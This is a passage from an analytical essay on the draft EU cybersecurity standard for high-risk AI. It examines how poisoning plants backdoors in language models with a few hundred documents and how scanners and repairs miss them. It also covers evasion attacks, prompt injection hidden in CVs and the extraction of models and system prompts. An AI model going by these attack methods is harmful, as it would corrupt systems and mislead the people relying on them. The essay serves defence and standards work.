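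The Commission's position is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it means that people who cannot or will not pay can read the cybersecurity standard only after the comment period has closed. If a security researcher then notices that a required test is easy to cheat, a correction will have to wait for the next edition. Free access at the enquiry stage would cost the standards bodies some sales, but that seems worthwhile for a standard about defending against attackers, because it would bring in comments from the people most likely to find faults.

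### Publication without a formal vote

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a standard skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. This adds to the problem, because the committee may publish a standard with faults that its own members have already reported. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated disputes among the experts over working methods and participation rules, and sees in them a tension between meeting the deadline and getting the standards technically right.

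How much harm this does depends on the fault. If a national body pointed out the stray reference to a standard for measuring software size, waiting for the correction would harm nobody. The missing heading for attacks that overload a model is more serious, because providers might have no specific requirement to prepare for them until the next edition. The committee's answers to comments would presumably count as working documents, so the public might never learn that someone had raised the problem.

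Defenders of the shortcut can reply that an imperfect text now helps providers more than a better one that arrives after the rules apply. JTC 21 is also supposed to start on the next version immediately. That partly answers Casarosa's complaint that nobody had set a timetable for keeping standards up to date, although it only settles when the work starts. Even after the Commission has reviewed the standard and the Official Journal has cited it, the European Parliament or a member state can object. The Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

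In the annex to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC still quoted their rule that a formal vote follows the public enquiry, listing it among the provisions that make the process transparent. But the vote is hard to rely on as a safeguard when they also reserve the right to skip it.

### What small firms told interviewers

In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) studied the process from the users' side through in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI in different sectors, with particular attention to start-ups and other small firms. Such interviews can show what problems companies have, but not how common each problem is. The sample included Mistral, a leading developer of language models, and Helsing, a defence company, neither of which is a typical small provider. The study was backed by the German AI Association, an industry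 body, and the General Catalyst Institute, and companies that face new rules have an interest in later deadlines.

OECD's *Making digital regulation work* summarises a study that found that implementing a single technical standard realistically takes six to twelve months. At the time, most of the standards were due between the end of 2025 and early 2026, and most of the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026. The study therefore found the timetable unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones.

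Postponing the rules for Annex III systems to December 2027 resolves much of the complaint, but perhaps not all of it for cybersecurity. If prEN 18282 comes out in early February 2027, as it would at the pace of EN 18286, a firm that needs six months will finish in August, and one that needs twelve will finish about two months after the rules apply. If it takes as long as the first Cyber Resilience Act standards and comes out in mid-June, even the faster firm will be about two weeks late. Firms can start earlier from the draft if they buy it and accept that it may change.

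Small firms also have to implement the standards on risk management and quality management, partly with the same staff. The cybersecurity draft may be among the harder ones for them, because analysing attacks on their own system takes expertise that a company of ten people may have to hire. Small firms are represented on the committee by Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that leads JTC 21's Working Group 2. That group is responsible for the risk and quality management standards, but Working Group 5 is responsible for the cybersecurity draft.

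## Whether poisoned data and components can be kept out or found

A small firm that buys the standard and hires someone who understands it is still limited by the available defences. Article 15(5) calls for measures to prevent and detect poisoning, but the evidence on how well they work is mixed.

### How poisoning works

A model adjusts its parameters to fit its training examples, so someone who alters the examples can alter the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* describes two kinds of attack. Sabotage makes a model worse at its ordinary work. In the guide's example, an attacker labels pictures of houses as fighter planes in the training data for a missile's camera, and the missile attacks houses. A good set of test pictures would reveal this because it would include houses. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker could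 mislabel only houses with white crosses on their doors, then paint a cross on the intended target. An ordinary test set would miss this backdoor because it contains no houses with such crosses.

The CV-ranking program could acquire a backdoor in the same way. Suppose someone working for a customer adds false records in which every member of an invented chess club got the job. The model learns to rank applicants higher if they mention the club. No honest applicant mentions it, so the program performs normally in tests. Inspecting the model doesn't help much either, because nobody can read its parameters the way a programmer reads code.

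The attacker may never touch the provider's own data. The software company fine-tunes a language model from another organisation, and any backdoor in that model may come with it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such a backdoor from malware hidden in a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against such malware, but a backdoor is learned behaviour, with no code for them to find.

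### What the draft counts as poisoning

For model poisoning, the free part of CEN-CENELEC's draft has only the Act's short description, the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

Spain's AI supervisory agency defines model poisoning differently in its non-binding guide to cybersecurity under Article 15 (AESIA, 2025). The guide uses the term for direct manipulation of a model, usually during an update or while several organisations train it together. It classes tampered components as supply chain attacks. The difference matters if an intruder edits the parameters of the company's finished ranking model. The training data and the language model used in training are intact, so the attack seems to fit neither of the draft's categories. The general duty of resilience in Article 15(5) still covers it, and the defence is mostly conventional security, which the draft leaves out.

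The draft's definition of data poisoning goes beyond the Act's by including data used during inference or retrieval. This makes technical sense because documents that a system looks up influence its answers much as training data does. OWASP AI Exchange applies the same protections to both. But altered training data can be checked before the next training run puts it into effect, whereas an altered document can affect answers at the next look-up. A poisoned document is easier to fix, because deleting it requires no retraining. If the employer keeps the documents, the provider can only build protections into the system, such as a log of who changed which recruiter's note.

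The word "inference" seems to make data poisoning too broad a category. The draft's definition of inference data includes user inputs, so a CV probably counts. On a literal reading, an applicant who hides text in a CV commits both data poisoning and model evasion, and the provider would need measures under both headings. The drafters probably meant stored data that the system relies on, and they could make that explicit.

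The standard's wider definition does not extend the Act's requirements, because the Act's own definition prevails. A provider that protected its training data but neglected its document store might meet the Act's requirement on data poisoning and still fall short of the standard. It would then lose the presumption of conformity and have to show by other means that the store was secure enough.

### Measures under Clauses 10.1 and 10.2

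The two clauses together take up about five pages, and only their headings are free to read. In this table, only the five headings and the words "impact limitation" come from the draft. The concrete measures come from the OWASP AI Exchange, and Clause 10 may require others.

| Heading | Data poisoning (10.1) | Model poisoning (10.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Record where data came from; restrict who can change it; train in a separate environment | Assess the supplier; verify the model file's signature and hash |
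| Detect | Look for outliers, meaning examples that differ statistically from the rest | Inspect the file for unexpected parts; run the model in isolation and watch what it does |
| Respond | Filter out extreme outliers; investigate milder ones | Restrict or switch off the affected functions; monitor more closely |
| Resolve | Restore an earlier version of the data | Fine-tune on clean data; remove parts of the network that the task does not need |
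| Control | Train several models on different parts of the data and ignore one that disagrees | Limit what the model can affect ("impact limitation") |

A provider would naturally go a little further than the guide. It could quarantine the milder outliers until someone has checked them, and after restoring the data it would have to retrain the model on the clean copy.

Each measure has limits, most of which the guide describes. Provenance records depend on suppliers telling the truth. Outlier detection misses poison that resembles normal data and removes rare but valid examples. In the CV program, those examples would include CVs from people with unusual careers, so a strict filter could make the ranking less fair to similar applicants. Comparing several models becomes less effective as an attacker poisons more of the data.

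### How much poison is enough

The OWASP AI Exchange also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. If an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, large models would be fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against this. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.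 The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was about 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 such documents.

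Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to the CV company. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Diluting poisoned data with clean data sometimes works. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted behaviour was answering Michael in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones produced the behaviour but 400 did not. With 1,500 poisoned examples, however, the behaviour peaked at between 42% and 62% in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples. A provider that doesn't know how many poisoned examples it has cannot tell whether it has added enough clean ones.

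Filtering is also harder when an attacker needs only a small number of poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and a filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain. Ordinary data cleaning can be stricter than that. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and the filters passed 5.5% of those, so an attempt on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The filters passed only slightly more of the genuine comments (7.2%), so they were not singling out poison.

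Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survived the later training that turns a language model into a usable product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained one kind of trigger and 10.5% of those that contained another. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

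That attack took about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the figure fell to 1.4%, in a single training run. So the threshold is not always 250 documents, and a complicated behaviour may take far more. The effect of model size also varies. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted were stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and later clean training weakened it more in larger models. Clean training may correct a general preference more easily than a reaction to a trigger that never appears in the clean data.

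### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

If some poison gets through, the provider has to look for its effects. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft's researchers built to do this. It uses the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives a model only the opening of a conversation and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then picks out recurring strings and adds them to ordinary prompts. A string is a likely trigger if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and the string makes the model's answers unusually uniform and different from normal.

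The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The false-alarm result is uncertain because a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a provider that rents a model through an online interface cannot scan it. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, and recommends combining it with other defences.

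It may also miss backdoors that leave little trace in memory. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested it on a new backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation. The paper's own method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The trusted model does not learn the hidden behaviour, so the two differ most on prompts close to the trigger. An auditor then reads the prompts with the largest differences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for one backdoor and 0.40 for another, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. An auditor would learn less from a collection without them.

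Hughes, Xing and colleagues doubt, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that anyone can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Every language model reacts to many harmless triggers, such as a request to answer in Spanish, so a search for unusual reactions would find many of these. The objection is weaker against Haselhorst and colleagues, because their method has a person decide which reactions are suspicious. It is also weaker for high-risk systems with a narrow purpose, because the CV company can guess that an attacker wants a higher rank.

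But knowing the attacker's aim is not always enough to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and searched for the triggers, already knowing the aim. Two versions of a standard search recovered none of them, and the best method recovered 42%. The searches did find other strings with the same effect. Those would still be useful to the CV company, since any meaningless string that helps an applicant is a fault.

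A detector may also work on only one kind of backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a detector built for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. It failed on six models in which the trigger changed how the model classified text. Ranking CVs is closer to classification, so a detector's success on chatbots is weak evidence that it would work on the CV program.

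The amount of poison also affects whether a backdoor is found. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audited 108 poisoned fine-tuned models and detected 61 to 64 of them in each of three runs when the auditors knew which task to check. The audit was best at catching the most damaging backdoors, finding 45 to 49 of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. When the audit also had to identify the task, it named the right one for only 53 to 56 of the 108 models, and for 11 or 12 of the 36 with the smallest dose of poison. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

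A provider can also watch for triggers while the system is running. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared methods of telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a simple trigger, all the methods eventually scored above 0.94. For a trigger that depended on context, two common outlier detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect.

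### Removing a backdoor

The most dependable way to resolve poisoning is to retrain from data and components the provider knows are clean. The CV company can do this if it kept an earlier copy of its hiring records and can tell when the false ones arrived. It cannot retrain the original language model, so if that model had a backdoor, the company would have to switch to another model or try to repair the one it has.

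A poisoned model can sometimes be repaired. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a method that cut the success rate of backdoors from 95–99% to below 1% while keeping the models useful. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor from one stage of training stopped working after the usual next stage, which teaches a model to prefer better answers, when that next stage used clean data.

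Other backdoors have survived similar treatment. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on poisoned reasoning examples and then for just as long on clean ones, and the attack still worked. Hu and colleagues also trained their agents on preferences, after which the stronger trigger's success rate had only fallen from 92.0% to 91.3%. These experiments used different models and attacks, so they don't show which difference decides the outcome. A provider can't assume that a repair method that worked on another model will work on its own.

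Checking a repair is also difficult. Retesting the model with the known trigger is not enough, because Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns that look quite different from the original trigger can activate the same backdoor. Even if a model no longer reacts to the chess club, a different pattern might still activate its backdoor.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out, because prevention, detection and repair can all fail. Such checks fit under the draft's heading on impact limitation, and they work even if nobody knows the trigger. They help less with the CV program, because the harmful action there is a score that looks ordinary. The nearest equivalent for that program is to have a recruiter read some applications without seeing the ranking.

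### What a poisoning resistance test can show

Clause 11.4, "Poisoning resistance testing", is less than a page long, and the free part of the draft gives only its title. The word "resistance" suggests a test in which the provider poisons a copy of its own system. The OWASP AI Exchange likewise recommends testing detection methods on datasets known to be poisoned.

The CV company could add 10, 50 and 250 false hiring records to copies of its fine-tuning data. It would count how many its filter caught, train a model on what remained and measure how far the chess club moved an applicant up the ranking. An assessor could repeat the test and compare the results with a limit set in advance. The company should report the number of false records as well as their share, because Souly and colleagues found that the number matters more.

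Such a test measures only how well the defences handle the poison the company thought of. A cleverer attacker might write records that look more natural or choose a trigger that depends on context, and the results could be much worse. The test also doesn't cover the original language model, which the company received already trained.

The company could scan that model, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 1% of downloadable models have a backdoor of the kind Microsoft's scanner handles best. If the scanner misses 12% of these and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the chance of such a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. But nobody knows what share of models actually have one, and the calculation leaves out every other kind of backdoor.

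Ordinary performance tests add almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, however many CVs the company uses, because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. A provider can therefore meet a duty to take measures against poisoning and measure how well they work, but not a duty to prove that its model contains no backdoor. Under Principle 4, the draft does not require such a guarantee.

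## Whether resistance to manipulated inputs can be shown

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's inputs rather than its training. Evasion is easier to test for than a backdoor because a tester can alter the finished model's inputs and count the errors. Researchers have tested image classifiers this way for more than a decade, and their results roughly show how much resistance a provider can demonstrate.

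### The worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the problem in a way that covers most of these attacks. A photograph reaches the model as a list of numbers, x, and has a correct label, y. The model's parameters are θ. The loss, L, is a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The attacker adds a change, δ, and looks for the one that does the most damage:

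maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the model gives a wrong answer on x + δ, the altered photograph is an adversarial example. The limit ε caps the size of the change. A common benchmark sets it at 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most eight steps, which a person would hardly notice. The limit is a modelling choice. Mądry and colleagues wanted altered pictures to look like the originals, but left better measures of similarity to later research.

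Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence, trains the model on attacked examples. For each example, the developer searches for the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered example. The aim is to minimise over θ the average of the maximum above. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no allowed attack could fool the model. But the search is approximate, so the developer knows only that its own search found no more damaging change.

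RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers defended against manipulated inputs, shows how far these defences have come. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets an attacker change each colour value of a pixel by at most eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
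| Ordinary model | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the ranking (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The attack succeeded against the ordinary model on almost every image. The best defended model did far better, but the attack still turned just over a fifth of its correct answers into wrong ones.

Measured accuracy under attack is also an upper limit on a model's true accuracy under attack, because it can fall when someone finds a better attack. RobustBench records several such cases. One defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% in the standard test to 64.20% under a different attack, and another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. An assessor should therefore ask which attacks the provider tried and how recent they were.

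The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The table understates this loss because its ordinary model is a smaller network than the best defended one. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones in *VanillaBench*. On CIFAR-10 with the eight-step limit, the defended models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the difference was 8.52 points. The defended ImageNet models averaged 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack, even with a limit of only four steps.

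Adversarial training may make a model less accurate for the great majority of people, who never attack it. This matters legally because Article 15 requires accuracy as well as cybersecurity. If few people have a reason to fool a system, its provider could reasonably decide against adversarial training and explain why.

A duty to "prevent" evasion can therefore mean a measured reduction in successful attacks, but not that every crafted input fails. A rise from 0% to 74% in accuracy on crafted inputs is a large improvement, but the figure can't be interpreted without the limit ε, the attacks used and the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

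### Guarantees within a radius

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated distance of the input can succeed, so a cleverer attacker cannot overturn it later. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the central result for one such method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the model classify each one and returns the most frequent answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so that change has little effect on the result.

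The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The system's answer stays the same for any change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where full brightness is 1.

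Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "stop sign" and the other 10% as "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. A change of that size could move one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or a thousand values by about five steps each. A sticker over one corner of the sign would easily change the image by more than that.

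More noise gives a larger radius only while the model can still recognise the picture. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images within a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% within a radius of 3.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) raised these figures to 74% and 29% by cleaning the noisy copies with an image-generating model and training the classifier on that model's worst mistakes. The test covered only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% could be off by eight or nine points either way.

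The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. A provider could produce such certificates in a laboratory, but a camera that has to respond in a fraction of a second could not certify each picture this way.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the sampling by using a network whose output can change at most K times as fast as its input. If the output is a distance m from the point where the answer would flip, no input change smaller than m/K can flip it. Earlier networks of this kind were small and did poorly on ImageNet. The new design works with one to two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

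A certificate would suit a standard that promises "objective criteria", because a second laboratory could recompute it. But it covers only changes below the radius, and the smoothing formula requires an input to which one can add a little noise, so it works for the brightness of a pixel but not for the words in a CV.

### How small is a "small perturbation"?

CEN-CENELEC's draft follows the research in defining an adversarial example as an "input that includes a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" and that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The draft's example is an image with artificial noise patterns. The definition doesn't set a numerical limit for "small" or specify whether it means hard for a person to see or small by some measurement.

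Real attackers have little reason to keep their changes small, because nobody outside the laboratory compares the attacker's picture with an original. Researchers limit the size of changes partly because this makes the mathematics manageable. An employee could wear brightly patterned glasses that make an attendance camera register a colleague instead, even though anyone nearby can see the glasses. An applicant who adds a hidden page to a CV also makes a large change, although the recruiter cannot see it.

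Neither the AI Act nor the draft's definition of model evasion sets a size limit, and Clause 10.3 is headed "Adversarial attacks or model evasion". Its measures should therefore apply to the glasses and the hidden page.

It is unclear whether the draft requires testing against manipulated inputs that involve more than small changes. Clause 11.5 is headed "Adversarial testing", and one of its subclauses is about identifying "relevant adversarial attacks". The draft defines adversarial examples as involving small changes, and a note to that definition ties adversarial attacks to such examples. A provider could therefore argue that it has to test only inputs with small changes.

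A narrow test can miss much of a model's weakness, even to small changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench ranking, measuring the size of changes in several ways because a model trained to resist a slight change to every pixel may be weak against a larger change to a few. The average worst-case gap was 23.5 percentage points. The drafters could remove the doubt by deleting "small" from the definition or by mentioning model evasion in Clause 11.5.

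### Measures under Clause 10.3

Clause 10.3 is between two and three pages long. The guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, is the best public indication of what the clause's five headings might cover. One of the guide's worked examples is a system that recognises employees on camera to record their attendance.

To prevent evasion, the provider of that system could train it on adversarial examples and standardise the pictures before the model receives them. AESIA also recommends defensive distillation, in which a model learns from another model's graded answers, and feature squeezing, which removes fine detail from the input. Mądry and colleagues had already cited both techniques in 2017 as defences whose guarantees were not well understood. Cohen and colleagues added that stronger attacks had since broken many defences that had only empirical support. A provider could therefore apply every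 measure in the guide and still have little evidence that its system resists manipulated inputs.

To detect manipulated inputs, the guide suggests training a separate network to recognise them and raising an alert when the model is unusually unsure of its answer. It also suggests keeping a history of inputs and looking for ones that are extremely similar, since they may come from someone searching for a version that fools the model. The provider can respond by slowing down or blocking the source, or by warning a member of staff in real time.

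An evasion is harder to resolve than data poisoning. The provider of the attendance system can correct the false record and add the picture that fooled the system to the next round of training. But there is no bad data to delete, because the weakness lies in what the model learned from good data, and a slightly different pair of glasses might still fool it.

Control may therefore be the most dependable of the five. If employees also have to present a badge, fooling the camera is not enough to create a false record. A manipulated picture doesn't affect the badge reader, so the provider doesn't have to know in advance what the attack will look like.

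### What the tester assumes about the attacker

Clause 11.5 is about a page long. It has subclauses on general requirements, choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and "Attacker knowledge assumptions". That last subject could affect the results more than any of the others.

Testers usually distinguish three levels of knowledge about the model, which AESIA's guide also mentions. In a white-box test, the tester has the model itself, including its parameters. In a black-box test, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box tests fall in between.

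The early model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 46% of images correctly when the attacker had full access to the model, and 64% when the attacker did not. The 18-point difference comes entirely from the assumption about the attacker. A provider could therefore raise its score by assuming that the attacker lacks full access, without making its system any more secure.

Keeping the model secret does not make that assumption safe. An attacker can develop an adversarial example on a similar model, and it will often work well enough on the real one. AESIA therefore advises providers to avoid widely used models as far as possible. The company behind the CV-ranking program can hardly follow this advice, because it builds on another organisation's language model. If that model is public, an applicant can test manipulated CVs on it before applying.

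It would be sensible for Clause 11.5 to require providers to assume that the attacker knows everything public about the system, and to justify any weaker assumption. A white-box test is worth doing even for a secret model, because it normally gives the lowest score of the three and that score remains valid if someone later steals the model.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Systems built on language models take instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can manipulate them by writing instructions of their own. This weakness is different from the one exploited by small changes to pixels. The draft distinguishes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions arrive inside a document or other data, from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives them to the system as input. A user of the CV program who typed a request meant to divert it from its intended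 use would be attempting direct injection.

A CV with hidden instructions to approve the applicant is normally an indirect prompt injection, because the recruiter is the user and the applicant only supplies a document. This is less clear if applicants upload their CVs to a website that scores them immediately. The applicant then supplies the instructions while interacting with the system, which is how a note in the draft describes the direct form. The distinction matters only if the draft requires different measures for the two forms.

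David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, uses the same example. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that data is never run as a command. But a language model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

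For this reason David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, and advises organisations to treat it as a risk that remains whatever defences they use. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. Like the Joint Research Centre's 2023 warning, this advice goes further than the draft's introduction, which does not suggest that a provider may have to choose a different technology.

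This argument applies to current language models and might not hold for a different design. Developers can also make injection harder by marking which part of the text is data, training the model to give priority to its own instructions, and looking for injection attempts, though defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. David C warns against relying on a list of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction, and against any product that promises to stop injection altogether.

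### Designing for an injection that succeeds

The blog post therefore puts more weight on limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model does. David C quotes the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model that reads e-mails from strangers should have no access to tools that strangers aren't allowed to use.

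Under this rule, the model in the CV program should not set an applicant's score after reading their CV, because applicants have no right to set their own scores. The company could come close to this by having the model only copy degrees, jobs and dates into fixed fields, and having ordinary code calculate the score from them. It would also process each CV separately, so that one applicant's text could not affect another's score. Hidden text might still put a false degree into a field, but a recruiter could check that against the visible CV. The ranking would be cruder, since the model could no longer judge how well someone's experience fits the job.

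An injection can do more damage when it targets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with other software, because the agent can act on the injected instructions. Joint guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advises organisations to work out beforehand what could go wrong. It also advises them to consider, where possible, other ways to handle repetitive tasks that may carry less risk than an agent, including dropping low-value tasks. Like the British advice on language models, the guidance treats the decision to use the technology as part of its security.

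### What the injection figures measure

In the survey for Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 32% of organisations reported a prompt injection attack. Darktrace sells security products, and the figure excludes attacks that nobody noticed and doesn't show how many attacks worked. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in 1% of real CVs, but that figure also covers attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

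The experiments by Baxi and colleagues come closer to measuring success, but their results depended on the other CVs in the pile. A provider therefore cannot rely on a success rate from someone else's experiment and has to test its own system with realistic groups of applicants.

If the company runs such a test with 300 different CVs containing hidden text and none gains a place, it can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, provided that future attacks resemble the ones it tried. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Most applicants get one attempt per job, but an applicant with a copy of the underlying model can make 99 attempts in private before applying. The test report should therefore include the number of attempts that the company expects an attacker to make.

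The condition that future attacks resemble past ones is the weak point, since a real attacker will look for something the company did not try. Fixed test collections cannot solve this problem. The company would need testers who know its defences and try to get around them. Clause 11.8, "Composite and red-team testing", could cover this.

### Whether one page on generative AI is enough

Clause 10.6 of CEN-CENELEC's draft, on threats related to generative AI models, including large language models, takes up less than a page in the German edition.

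That looks too little for systems like the CV program. David C notes that prompt injection is first on OWASP's list of attacks for applications of this kind, and it is still reported regularly. Clause 10.3 gets more than twice as much space, and its vocabulary comes largely from research on images. None of the headings in Clause 11 mentions prompt injection, so a provider could work through all of them without ever testing a CV with hidden text.

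Defenders of the draft can reply that the other clauses apply to language models too. An injected instruction counts as model evasion, so Clause 10.3 covers it. The clause on data poisoning also applies if the instruction sits in a document store, and the clause on confidentiality applies if the instruction makes the system reveal its hidden prompts. Repeating this in Clause 10.6 would make the standard longer without adding requirements. Detailed advice on language models would also become outdated quickly, so it belongs in OWASP's *AI Exchange*, which has grown to 383 pages and changes constantly.

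The reply is convincing for the measures, because marking data, limiting privileges and involving a recruiter all fit under the headings of Clause 10.3. It is weaker for the tests, because the best-developed ways to show resistance to evasion depend on a limit ε or a radius R, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a paragraph of text. If Clause 11.5 is about small perturbations, the provider has no established method for showing resistance to injection.

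Two more sentences in clause 10.6 could deal with this. One could require providers of systems built on language models to test for both forms of injection, with testers who know the defences. The other could require them to document the worst thing a successful injection could do. For the CV program, that would be interviewing the wrong person, and the company would have to explain how anyone would find out.

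## Whether stolen models and leaked data can be prevented

A provider can keep a model's parameters secret, but users have to see its answers, and each answer carries a little information about the model and the data behind it. Confidentiality attacks collect that information through the ordinary interface, unlike the theft of model files by an intruder, which the draft counts as conventional cybersecurity.

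### Three attacks and the hidden instructions

In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs, keeps the answers and uses the pairs to rebuild the model or train an imitation. An attacker can sometimes rebuild a simple model with school algebra. Suppose the CV-ranking program multiplied 20 facts about each applicant by fixed weights, then added up the results and a constant. The attacker could calculate the 20 weights and the constant from the exact scores of 21 suitably different CVs. If the program showed only "invite" or "reject", the attacker would need far more CVs.

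Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer what its training data looked like. An attacker might keep adjusting an invented face until an attendance camera's confidence score for a certain employee is as high as possible, and end up with a picture that resembles that employee. Membership inference is used only to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they were trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that the record was one of them.

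The definition in CEN-CENELEC's draft covers all three attacks. It also covers system prompts and embedded instructions, which Article 15(5) does not mention. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions given to a language model. In the CV program, it might include an instruction to favour public-sector experience, and an applicant who learned this would know what to write. Prompt injection can expose the system prompt, and no defence reliably stops it. The company would do well to write the prompt as if applicants will one day read it, and to keep passwords out of it.

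### Why the law covers a model that still works

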